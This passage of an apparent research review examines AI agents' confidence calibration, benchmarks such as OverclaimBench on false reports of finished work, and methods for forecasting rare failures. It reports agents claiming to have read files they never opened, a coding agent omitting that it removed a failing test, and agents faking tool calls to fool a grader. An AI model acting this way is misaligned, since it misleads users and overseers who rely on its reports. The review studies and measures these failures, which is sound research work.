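A logistic regression then turns the features, x, into a probability of success:

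P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

HTC fits the weights w and the constant b to runs with known outcomes. A weighted sum w·x + b of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 1.1 gives 75%. One version keeps all 48 features, while a reduced version sets the weights of less useful ones to zero. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 labelled runs, neural networks made larger errors on average, and their results varied much more.

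HTC did well when Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.59, while the reduced version of HTC had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71. Temperature scaling of the last step's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.61, so HTC's main advantage over temperature scaling was better discrimination.

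They then fitted the calibrator on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others. The table gives results for the reduced version, and the brackets give results for a calibrator fitted on the test benchmark itself.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | HotpotQA (questions that combine two sources) | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.064 (0.055) | 0.681 (0.665) |
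| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | StrategyQA | 0.028 (0.055) | 0.689 (0.665) |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 0.081 (0.048) | 0.792 (0.816) |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |

Moving from SimpleQA to HotpotQA made neither measure worse, while moving to GPQA made both worse. The feature weights suggest that this is because useful signs of failure came from several kinds of feature on SimpleQA but mostly from the first and last steps on GPQA.

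On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred calibrator separated successes from failures as well as one fitted on that benchmark, but its probabilities were far too high. The ECE and Brier scores are consistent with an agent that succeeded on about 10% of questions while the calibrator predicted about 60% on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the move from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, but a large drop in the success rate would have the same effect.

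Fitting the calibrator on more varied tasks improved calibration. Zhang and colleagues fitted one on seven pooled benchmarks and tested it on GAIA's research tasks. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with about 0.26 for calibrators fitted on a single domain and 0.142 for one fitted on GAIA itself. Its AUROC was 0.647, below the 0.686 of the calibrator fitted on GAIA and not much above the 0.607 of the last step's token probabilities. In this test, the pooled calibrator gave good probabilities on average but was only modestly useful for identifying failed runs.

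A calibrator can also adapt to a new task from a few examples. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) represent each run as a path through a space where similar actions and results lie close together. Classifiers fitted on some attempts at a task predicted the outcomes of other attempts at the same task with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Their model, Precog-RM, learns to make these predictions from a few examples, and it worked on unseen tasks and with unseen agents. This approach suits training, where an agent attempts each task many times, and stopping attempts early when they were likely to fail saved up to 47% of the computation. It is less suited to a job that an agent does only once.

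### Scoring every step against the final result

Hathidara trained the ALFWorld household agent itself. At each step, the agent states its confidence, c, that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, every step receives the reward 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the attempt fails, a step where the agent stated 80% confidence receives 0.36, and one where it stated 20% receives 0.96.

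The agent makes a group of six attempts at each task. Training strengthens a step according to the sum of two differences: the attempt's outcome minus the group's success rate, and the step's own reward minus the group's average reward. The agent therefore learns to forecast its success while it learns to do the task. Hathidara also rewarded the correct output format and added a term that discouraged the agent from giving every step the same extreme confidence.

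Hathidara tried four versions of the reward and tested each agent on 128 new household tasks. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from a general drop in confidence. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, at best slightly better than that agent's.

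The agents also became better at recognizing which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a task. When Hathidara pooled all tasks, the AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 before training to between 0.74 and 0.79 afterwards. Within single tasks, it was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version brought a significant gain. The trained agents also recognized hard tasks sooner, whereas before training, the agent's most likely answer at the first step was 50% on every task Hathidara checked.

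The training method may explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, lower confidence earns a higher reward at every step, so the agent learns to expect failure on such tasks from the start. There is no successful attempt to compare with the failed ones. Hathidara suggests that learning to tell successful attempts from failed ones requires a training signal that contrasts attempts at the same task.

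Hathidara repeated the training from scratch in a second environment, the text-adventure games of TextWorld. This shows that the method can work elsewhere, but not that confidence learned on the household tasks carries over to the games. The agent got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, by 0.07 in AUROC over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole runs. The calibration reward may not have caused the early gain, since an agent rewarded only for the task and the output format reached an AUROC of 0.52 over those steps, compared with 0.51 for the calibrated agent.

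### Signals that training reverses

Training can also change what other signals mean. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so it is low when a few tokens get most of the probability. In a separate experiment with recorded runs, Hathidara compared low entropy and stated confidence as predictors of success.

| Environment | Low entropy, before training | Stated confidence, before | Low entropy, after | Stated confidence, after |
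|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| TextWorld | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| WebShop | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

Before training, low entropy was the better predictor in all three environments. After training, its AUROC was below 0.5 in two of them, which means that the model tended to be more certain of its wording in steps that led to failure. Training had made the model more certain of its wording in general, and in ALFWorld the average entropy fell from 0.145 to 0.025. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successful steps, but the reversal also appeared in TextWorld.

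HTC's features come from token probabilities too, so a developer who trains an agent further should probably refit the calibrator. How much this matters may depend on the kind of training. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a companion model to estimate a question-answering model's confidence. When the companion came from a different stage of the main model's training, its AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 and its ECE between 0.09 and 0.12. The benefit was less consistent for models trained longer with RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence. The paper suggests that reasoning about confidence changes the main model's internal activations.

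### Search tools, code tools and confidence

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three settings: without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

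| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, while a search returns passages whether or not they answer the question. This fits Chandradevan and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B abstained far more often when the search tool reported that it had found nothing. But the search and code tasks also covered different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Even with code and reinforcement learning, the model was nearly 90% confident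 in its wrong answers.

To reduce this overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues first tried the RLCR reward. It cut the ECE sharply, but the smallest agent's accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary training. Under RLCR, correct and wrong answers both receive a reward of 0 if the agent states 0% confidence. If the agent states its true chance of success, p, the expected reward is p², so raising p from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. The reward therefore gives the agent little incentive to improve on hard questions rather than give poor answers with low confidence. The smallest agent's AUROC rose to 0.94, which would be misleading without the accuracy figure.

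Their alternative keeps a gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers, whatever confidence, q, the agent states:

- correct: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong: −β₂q².

A correct answer now gets a reward of at least 1, and a wrong one gets at most 0. Expected reward is highest at a confidence of q = β₁p/(β₁p + β₂(1 − p)), which equals p only if β₁ = β₂. With equal weights, raising p from 10% to 20% adds at least 0.1 to the expected reward.

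Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with this reward on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 other factual questions. On this test, a seven-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.44 and 0.78 after ordinary training. Accuracy was 41% in both cases. The agent trained with this reward had a higher ECE on the two training benchmarks, at 0.24 and 0.33, so the new questions did not visibly worsen its calibration. But they were still short factual questions, and the agent searched the same copy of Wikipedia as in training.

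Xuan and colleagues report that, in a harder test with a live web search engine, the agents remained better calibrated than agents with ordinary training. However, live search also raised accuracy to between 70% and 85%, which by itself makes an overconfident agent look better calibrated.

The mathematics experiment used a separate agent trained with the code interpreter, so it tests the reward, not the transfer of learned confidence. The agent's ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500. On the harder AIME problems, it fell from about 0.69 to 0.57 for 2024 and 0.52 for 2025. Harder problems were enough to leave the agent badly overconfident, even with the same subject and tool.

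### From mathematics to general knowledge

Studies of models that answer single questions have tested them further from their training data. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 30,000 mathematics problems and tested them on science and general knowledge. The model states its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. The target for the first estimate is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that were correct, and the target for the second is whether this answer was correct. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 75% for all eight, while the second is 100% for the six correct attempts and 0% for the other two.

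The table shows results for the late estimate of a 7-billion-parameter model. The accuracy and AUROC are for the CALIBER model.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar mathematics | 78% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
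| SimpleQA, without search | 5% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

CALIBER's result on GPQA shows that some of the learned confidence carried over. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it must have been at least 75% on the mathematics problems and at most 48% on GPQA. The model was therefore at least 27 points less confident on the harder subject, although it had no labelled answers from it. But the AUROC on GPQA was no higher than before the calibration training. As with Hathidara's agent, the model's confidence seems to have reflected how hard the questions were, but not which answers were wrong.

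The model did not lower its confidence nearly enough on SimpleQA. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, had an even higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.40), although its ECE on GPQA was only 0.03.

A model can appear well calibrated without having learned anything transferable. In one of their comparison methods, Finlay and colleagues had the model state its confidence only before reasoning. With this method, the larger model had an ECE of 0.02 on mathematics but an AUROC of only 0.51. Its ECE was 0.19 on GPQA, 0.18 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on SimpleQA. The four ECEs are consistent with a model that states about 80% confidence on every question, which is close to its accuracy on mathematics.

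A low ECE on familiar questions was also a poor guide to which method would do better on unfamiliar ones. Finlay and colleagues swapped CALIBER's targets, training the early estimate to predict whether the single answer was correct and the late one to predict the share of correct attempts. For the smaller model, the swap slightly improved ECE on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but made it much worse on SimpleQA, from 0.30 to 0.53.

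### When the ranking survives and the probabilities don't

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026), a study of video models, gives the clearest case of calibration failing while discrimination survives. It fits a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. This differs from predicting whether the answer will be correct, since a model can have the evidence and misread it, but both predictions face the same problem of transfer.

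The probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on clips like those used to fit it. On an external benchmark, its AUROC was still 0.75, but its ECE was 0.81. The evidence was present in 69% of the original clips but only 13% of the benchmark clips, to which the probe gave an average probability of 94%. Correcting for the change in base rate would lower a probability of 94% to about 51%, still far above 13%, so the base rate wasn't the only thing that had changed.

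Labels from eight of the new videos were enough to set a better threshold, which raised the probe's accuracy from 14% to 86%. But always answering "not enough evidence" would have been right 87% of the time. The new labels stopped the probe from classifying nearly every clip as having enough evidence, and its remaining value was in ranking the clips.

Across these studies, a change in difficulty seems to hurt calibration more than a change of subject. CALIBER's ECE rose by only 0.05 from mathematics to general knowledge, where accuracy was 15 points lower. Calibration failed badly on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA without search and the external video benchmark, where the success rate or the base rate was very low. Calibration can worsen even within one subject. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, moving from one set of mathematics problems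 to another raised the average ECE of the recalibrated token probabilities from 0.045 to 0.14.

Discrimination degraded less. It fell clearly when Zhang and colleagues moved from SimpleQA to GPQA, but barely changed on Humanity's Last Exam or the external videos. However, it was often weak before the shift. An AUROC that stays at 0.65 is still too low to identify most failures without many false alarms.

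A method can at least avoid setting a threshold that its data don't support. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes such a method for an alarm that predicts robot failures. The developer sets targets for the false-alarm rate and for how often the alarm catches failures early. For most of the targets tested, the method set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments. The alarm met its targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met them more often than two conformal methods did, but with no guarantee.

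### A test with withheld faults

None of these studies tests trained confidence on a long task with a kind of fault absent from training. GAIA is the closest to ordinary agent work, but Zhang and colleagues added no faults to it. Hathidara's runs had at most 30 steps.

A direct test would use tasks of several hundred steps in, say, five environments, with five kinds of fault. Researchers would train the agent's confidence on four environments and four kinds of fault, then freeze it. They would test it on the withheld fault in familiar environments, on familiar faults in the withheld environment, and on the withheld fault in the withheld environment. They should withhold each environment and fault in turn, because a single withheld fault might resemble one used in training.

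Each task would run with and without the fault. If a shortened table lowered the success rate from 80% to 30%, trained confidence that carries over fully should also fall by about 50 points. An agent that had learned only its usual success rate would not change its confidence. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on either success rate would be about 9 points or less, small enough to tell these results apart.

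The withheld fault should come in two forms, one with a clue in the trajectory, such as an earlier directory listing that gives the table's full row count, and one without. Unchanged confidence in the faulty runs would show that training had failed if there was a clue, but not if there was none, because no forecaster could then identify those runs from the trajectory.

The comparison should include an agent that practises stating its confidence without any reward for accuracy, and a calibrator such as HTC fitted on the same runs. All attempts at the same task should go in either the training data or the test data, not both. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) splits its data this way when fitting probes to an agent's internal activations, and compares the probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far.

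Researchers should publish the results before adding any labels from the new conditions, then add a few and measure again. If the agent still separates good attempts from bad ones but its probabilities are wrong, a developer can correct the probabilities with a small sample of new runs. If its confidence doesn't change in response to the withheld fault, even when there is a clue, the developer would have to identify each important fault in advance and train for it.

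## False reports of finished work: mistaken belief or misreporting?

Training an agent to state accurate confidence helps its user only if its final report reflects what it believes. Suppose an agent opens 41 of 100 files and reports that it read all of them. Better calibration could correct the report if the agent lost track and wrongly believes it opened every file, but calibration alone would not if the agent has the right count and misreports it.

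### How agents hallucinate

An agent can invent a tool's result, or even the tool itself. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives models requests they can't fulfil with the tools they have. In one task, the model has no tools, and the researchers check whether it invents, for example, a clock function and the time the function returned. In the other, it has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tasks, the model should say that it lacks the necessary tool. The distances that Lv and colleagues' agents made up after a fatal error are the same type of hallucination.

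Agents also invent facts about files and web pages. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) cites earlier tests in which agents invented buttons that a page didn't have, or assumed that a failed action had succeeded. These errors are hard to study because they vary from run to run, so MIRAGE-Bench uses snapshots of a run and evaluates only the agent's next action.

In everyday use, agents often give false accounts of their own work. Yang and colleagues, who described the failed database repair, checked 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In the rest, it had misreported an observation, cited evidence that didn't support the claim,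 or given a faulty technical explanation.

Serious cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) counted overselling as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organization that ran the study.

A final answer can also be false because of something the agent stated much earlier. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, give an example:

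1. While planning, the agent matched the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions.
2. It used these wrong definitions as inputs to a Python program.
3. The program calculated a result from them.
4. The agent gave an incorrect final answer based on that result.

If this agent had reported that it calculated its answer in Python, the report would have been true. Only the first step was wrong, and the later steps gave the agent no reason for doubt.

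Such errors are hard to trace even with the full trajectory. Liu and colleagues had people mark the first step whose correction would have made the final answer right, then asked 13 models to find it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41% of cases. On errors in using tools, the five proprietary models averaged 12%. GPT-5 found the step in 40% of runs with up to five steps but in 24% of runs with eleven or more. The test runs were harder than average, because Liu and colleagues discarded those on which four model judges all agreed. Their definition of "hallucination" is also broad and includes arithmetic mistakes.

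### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to compare agents' reports of finished work with their transcripts. They tested eight proprietary models and four open-weight ones. In each run, an agent had to review a collection of files containing planted defects and write a one-page brief.

| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
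| Infrastructure review | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | The service authorizes only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Sprint planning for a software team | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is generous, so any run that fell short had certainly left something unread. For those runs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the final response claimed a complete review, failed to mention the gap or admitted it. Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgement eight times, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases.

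Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9% of the total. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%. Agents therefore misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs. The rate ranged from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less likely to mislead the user about files they hadn't opened.

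Some of the false claims greatly overstated how much the agent had read. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, claimed to have read the full source code, and missed all four defects. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them.

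When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when they opened every file. The unread material probably accounts for much of this difference, since agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't. When agents admitted a gap, they missed even more defects (77%), but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

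### What subagents changed

A main agent can split a long review among subagents that it starts and instructs. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models with subagents either required or forbidden, using 600 runs in each condition.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file unopened | 57.0% | 32.5% |
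| Incomplete runs that misled the user | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All runs that misled the user | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Requiring subagents led to better reviews and cut the total number of misleading reports by about a third. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to admit it. This change came from the Claude models, since the GPT models misled in more than 90% of their incomplete runs with or without the requirement. Delegation also changed which runs were incomplete, and those that remained incomplete may have been harder, so the higher rate of misleading reports among them doesn't prove that delegation made agents less honest.

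### Evidence for mistaken belief

An agent that delegates work can make a false report in good faith. If a subagent skips half of its files and reports that it read them all, the main agent may pass on the claim, having seen no sign that it is false. An agent can also mislead itself through its own notes. Suppose it writes "all files reviewed" at step 30 after reading only some of them, and by step 300 that note is the only record of the review left in its context. It would then repeat the claim because the note supports it.

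The failed database repair also looks like a case of mistaken belief. The agent discovered its error only when it re-examined the code after the user complained.

Agents can also be wrong about a text they have just read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one proof with a defective step and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the step in its correct, familiar form without noting the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the defective step had none. They interpret these reports as a sign that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page, but they don't claim to have established this.

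### Evidence for misreporting

Forgetting is a poor explanation for many of the false claims in OverclaimBench. The files in the security audit total about 17,000 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. When Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read the full source code, the record of which files it had opened should still have been in its context.

Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This pattern doesn't look like miscounting either, because an agent that had lost count should make most of its false claims after missing only a few files.

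Some agents also reported incomplete work accurately. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap in its findings. At least this model could therefore keep track of what it had read in this task, although the agents that claimed a complete review may not have kept track.

An agent's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In one of Zhang's cases, a coding agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. Just before its report, it noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. It reported "Integration Tests Converted" and didn't mention the removal. The agent had not lost track of the removal, though it may have considered it too minor to mention.

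Sometimes an agent falsifies the record of its work. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents expected a grader to inspect their trajectories and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Mistaken belief can't easily explain this, and a check that compares reports with transcripts could miss it.

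### Having the information and using it

A false report may also fall between mistaken belief and deliberate misreporting. An agent may write what reports of finished reviews usually contain, without checking the record available to it. In that case, it neither holds a considered false belief nor chooses to hide the truth.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both about training. One is that graders gave higher marks to reports that claimed complete work, because they couldn't tell whether the work was complete. The other is that training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so an agent could learn either to do the work or to report it done. Both explanations are compatible with an agent that knows its report is false and with one that never checks, so they don't settle which is happening.

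OverclaimBench can't distinguish mistaken belief from misreporting, because its definition of overclaiming deliberately leaves out intent. Smyth and colleagues also chose not to question the agents separately afterwards, one of several precautions to keep agents from recognizing a test and changing their behavior. Their transcripts show that the reports were false, but not what the agents would have said about their coverage if asked directly.

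### Tests that separate the explanations

The simplest test is to copy the run just before the agent writes its report and ask the copy which files it opened. Researchers could make clear that an incomplete list carries no penalty. If the agent opened 41 of 100 files and the copy lists those 41, but the original reports a complete review, the agent had the information it needed to report accurately. If the copy lists all 100, it may be mistaken, or it may be knowingly giving the same false account.

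Researchers could also ask the copy for its confidence that it opened each file. If it gives 95% for the opened files and 5% for the others, its private confidence is accurate, and the false report isn't a calibration failure. If it gives 95% for every file, it is overconfident by 54 percentage points, and its confidence doesn't distinguish opened files from unopened ones.

These questions may prompt the copy to look back through a record that the original never consulted. Two changes to the original run would help with this problem. In one, the agent receives an accurate list of the files it opened before it writes the report. In the other, it receives no list but is told that an accurate account of partial work will earn full credit. If the list alone makes the reports accurate, the agents either lacked the information or weren't using it. If the reports stay false with the list and become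 accurate only with the promise of credit, the agents were misreporting.

Sethi and colleagues required a model to declare each retrieval OK or FAILED before answering, which is close to part of this design. The requirement nearly eliminated dishonest responses without giving the model any new information, but the model only had to judge a tool result, not report on a long run.

Yang and colleagues provide evidence that trajectories usually contain enough information to expose a false report. They gave GPT-6 Astra 419 work reports with the trajectories that preceded them. When simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, the model scored about 80% on macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. With instructions based on the types of false claim the researchers had found, it scored 93%. These results don't show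 whether the reporting agent had noticed the evidence itself.

An agent's admission after a challenge is weaker evidence. It may have discovered the error only then, as in the database repair, or it may simply be agreeing with the user.

An agent's reasoning can reveal what it knew, but agents can also talk themselves out of a doubt. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in a conflict between honesty, keeping a confidence and completing a task for an employee. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and then made it anyway. Of these, 18 argued the doubt away before sending the claim, and 12 came to treat the claim as true. An agent can therefore start with accurate information and reach a false belief that suits its task. A test that measured its belief only at the end would classify it as sincerely mistaken.

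Adding an instruction to be honest made the agents' reasoning less informative. With the instruction, 28 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it. But only 12 of the 28 first acknowledged the falsehood in their reasoning, compared with 21 of the 30. The lack of an admission is therefore weak evidence that an agent believed its claim. Users of many recent models also see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave such admissions out.

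These tests covered single tool results and confidential information, so neither directly shows what agents believe when they falsely report finishing a review. The evidence for misreporting is strongest where the agent's reasoning contradicts its report. For the other false claims in OverclaimBench, the agents very likely had the information, but it is unclear whether they used it.

### False reports under ordinary conditions

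Unfamiliar conditions aren't necessary for false reports. Reviewing files is an ordinary task for a coding agent, and no tool in OverclaimBench returned a fault. Yang and colleagues' reports came from everyday software development. Task length doesn't explain all false reports either, since the security audit covers only about 2,300 lines of code.

Task difficulty still affects how often agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered defects partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so their rates apply to demanding reviews. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. The explanation based on easy training tasks also involves a distribution shift, because an agent that always finished its work in training would face a new situation when the work became tedious.

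Training an agent to be honest about impossible tasks may not make it honest about tedious tasks that it abandons. OpenAI reported that it reduced false claims by o3 by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for honestly admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. If OpenAI trained them in the same way, they may have learned to admit that a task can't be done, but not that they stopped early.

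Researchers could measure the effect of unfamiliar conditions by varying the number of files from 10 to 500 while keeping the file type and instructions the same. One file in each collection should be unreadable, so that even the smallest review is incomplete. If agents disclosed the unreadable file in small reviews but not in large ones, size would affect their honesty as well as their coverage. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar file format would show whether novelty has a separate effect.

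## Can rare failures be estimated before deployment?

Agents misled the user in about 55% of OverclaimBench runs, so a few dozen runs would have revealed the problem. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs may never appear in a test, but a company that gives an agent 100,000 jobs a month would see it about ten times a month.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

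(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above 0.3%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs. If one of those 30,000 runs fails, the upper bound rises to 4.7 divided by the number of runs, or 1.6 in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. If the checker finds only a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn). Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that caught only about one in six of the wrong answers based on truncated results. With that detection rate, ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 180,000 runs with no detected failures.

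Repeated runs of the same task also provide less information than runs of different tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's records of 26 models on 228 software tasks. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. A statistical model that treats attempts as independent predicted about 60%. If attempts at a task always agreed, 100 attempts at each of 300 tasks would provide no more information than one attempt at each, and the bound would be 1%.

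The bound also applies only to the kinds of runs in the test. Suppose all 30,000 clean runs had working tools, but in real use 1% of runs contain a silently truncated table, and the agent gives a wrong answer in 38% of those. Its failure rate from this fault alone is 0.38%, which is 38 times the bound. More generally, if a share q of real runs are of a kind that the test left out, the overall failure rate is

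(1 − q) · p_tested + q · p_omitted.

If an agent completes n independent test tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for tasks of that kind is about 3/n. But if the test omits a share q of the tasks found in real use, it doesn't measure the failure rate on those tasks, which could be as high as 1. The upper bound for real use is therefore about 3/n + q, and more testing of the same kind reduces only 3/n.

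### Shorter tests

Developers often save money by running only part of a benchmark. In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) argue that random subsets tend to drop the rare, severe cases. Their benchmark has 120 scripted episodes that test five ways an agent's memory can cause harm, such as disclosing one user's information to another. They ran five small models on all 120 episodes, then repeatedly drew random subsets of 24. On average, a subset contained 20% of the failures and was enough to identify 60% of the "high-risk" models, meaning the two with the lowest pass rates.

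A random fifth of the episodes should contain about a fifth of the failures, so this doesn't show that random selection favors mild cases. But when severe failures are rare, a random subset often contains none. If only one of the 120 episodes exposes a severe failure, a random subset of 24 misses it 80% of the time. If three do, it misses all three 51% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues' method selects episodes that separate the models well, and it identified both high-risk models with 24 episodes. But it relies on earlier results from similar models, so it has no basis for selecting an episode that exposes a failure none of them had. The failures in this benchmark were also far from rare. One model with an average success score of 78% passed only one of the 24 episodes on disclosing information, which shows how an average can hide a serious weakness.

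### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Researchers can learn more from tests if they measure how close each run came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces an unwanted behavior. A query that produces the behavior once in 1,000 attempts and one that produces it once in a million will both look safe in a single attempt. Researchers can distinguish them by running many attempts or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words.

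The method then extrapolates from the most failure-prone queries in the test. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is high enough. Setting that share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b, so ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

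Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Because a is negative, the forecast rises with n, and each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is two thirds in this invented example with 1,000 test queries.

| Share of queries above this level | Source | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Measured | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Measured | 4.6 | 1% |
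| 1 in 10,000 | Forecast | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Forecast | 2.0 | 13% |

No query in the test produced the behavior more than about 1% of the time, but the worst of 100,000 queries should produce it about 13% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces a failure. This can be high even if every pᵢ is low. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%.

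One test of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. In forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

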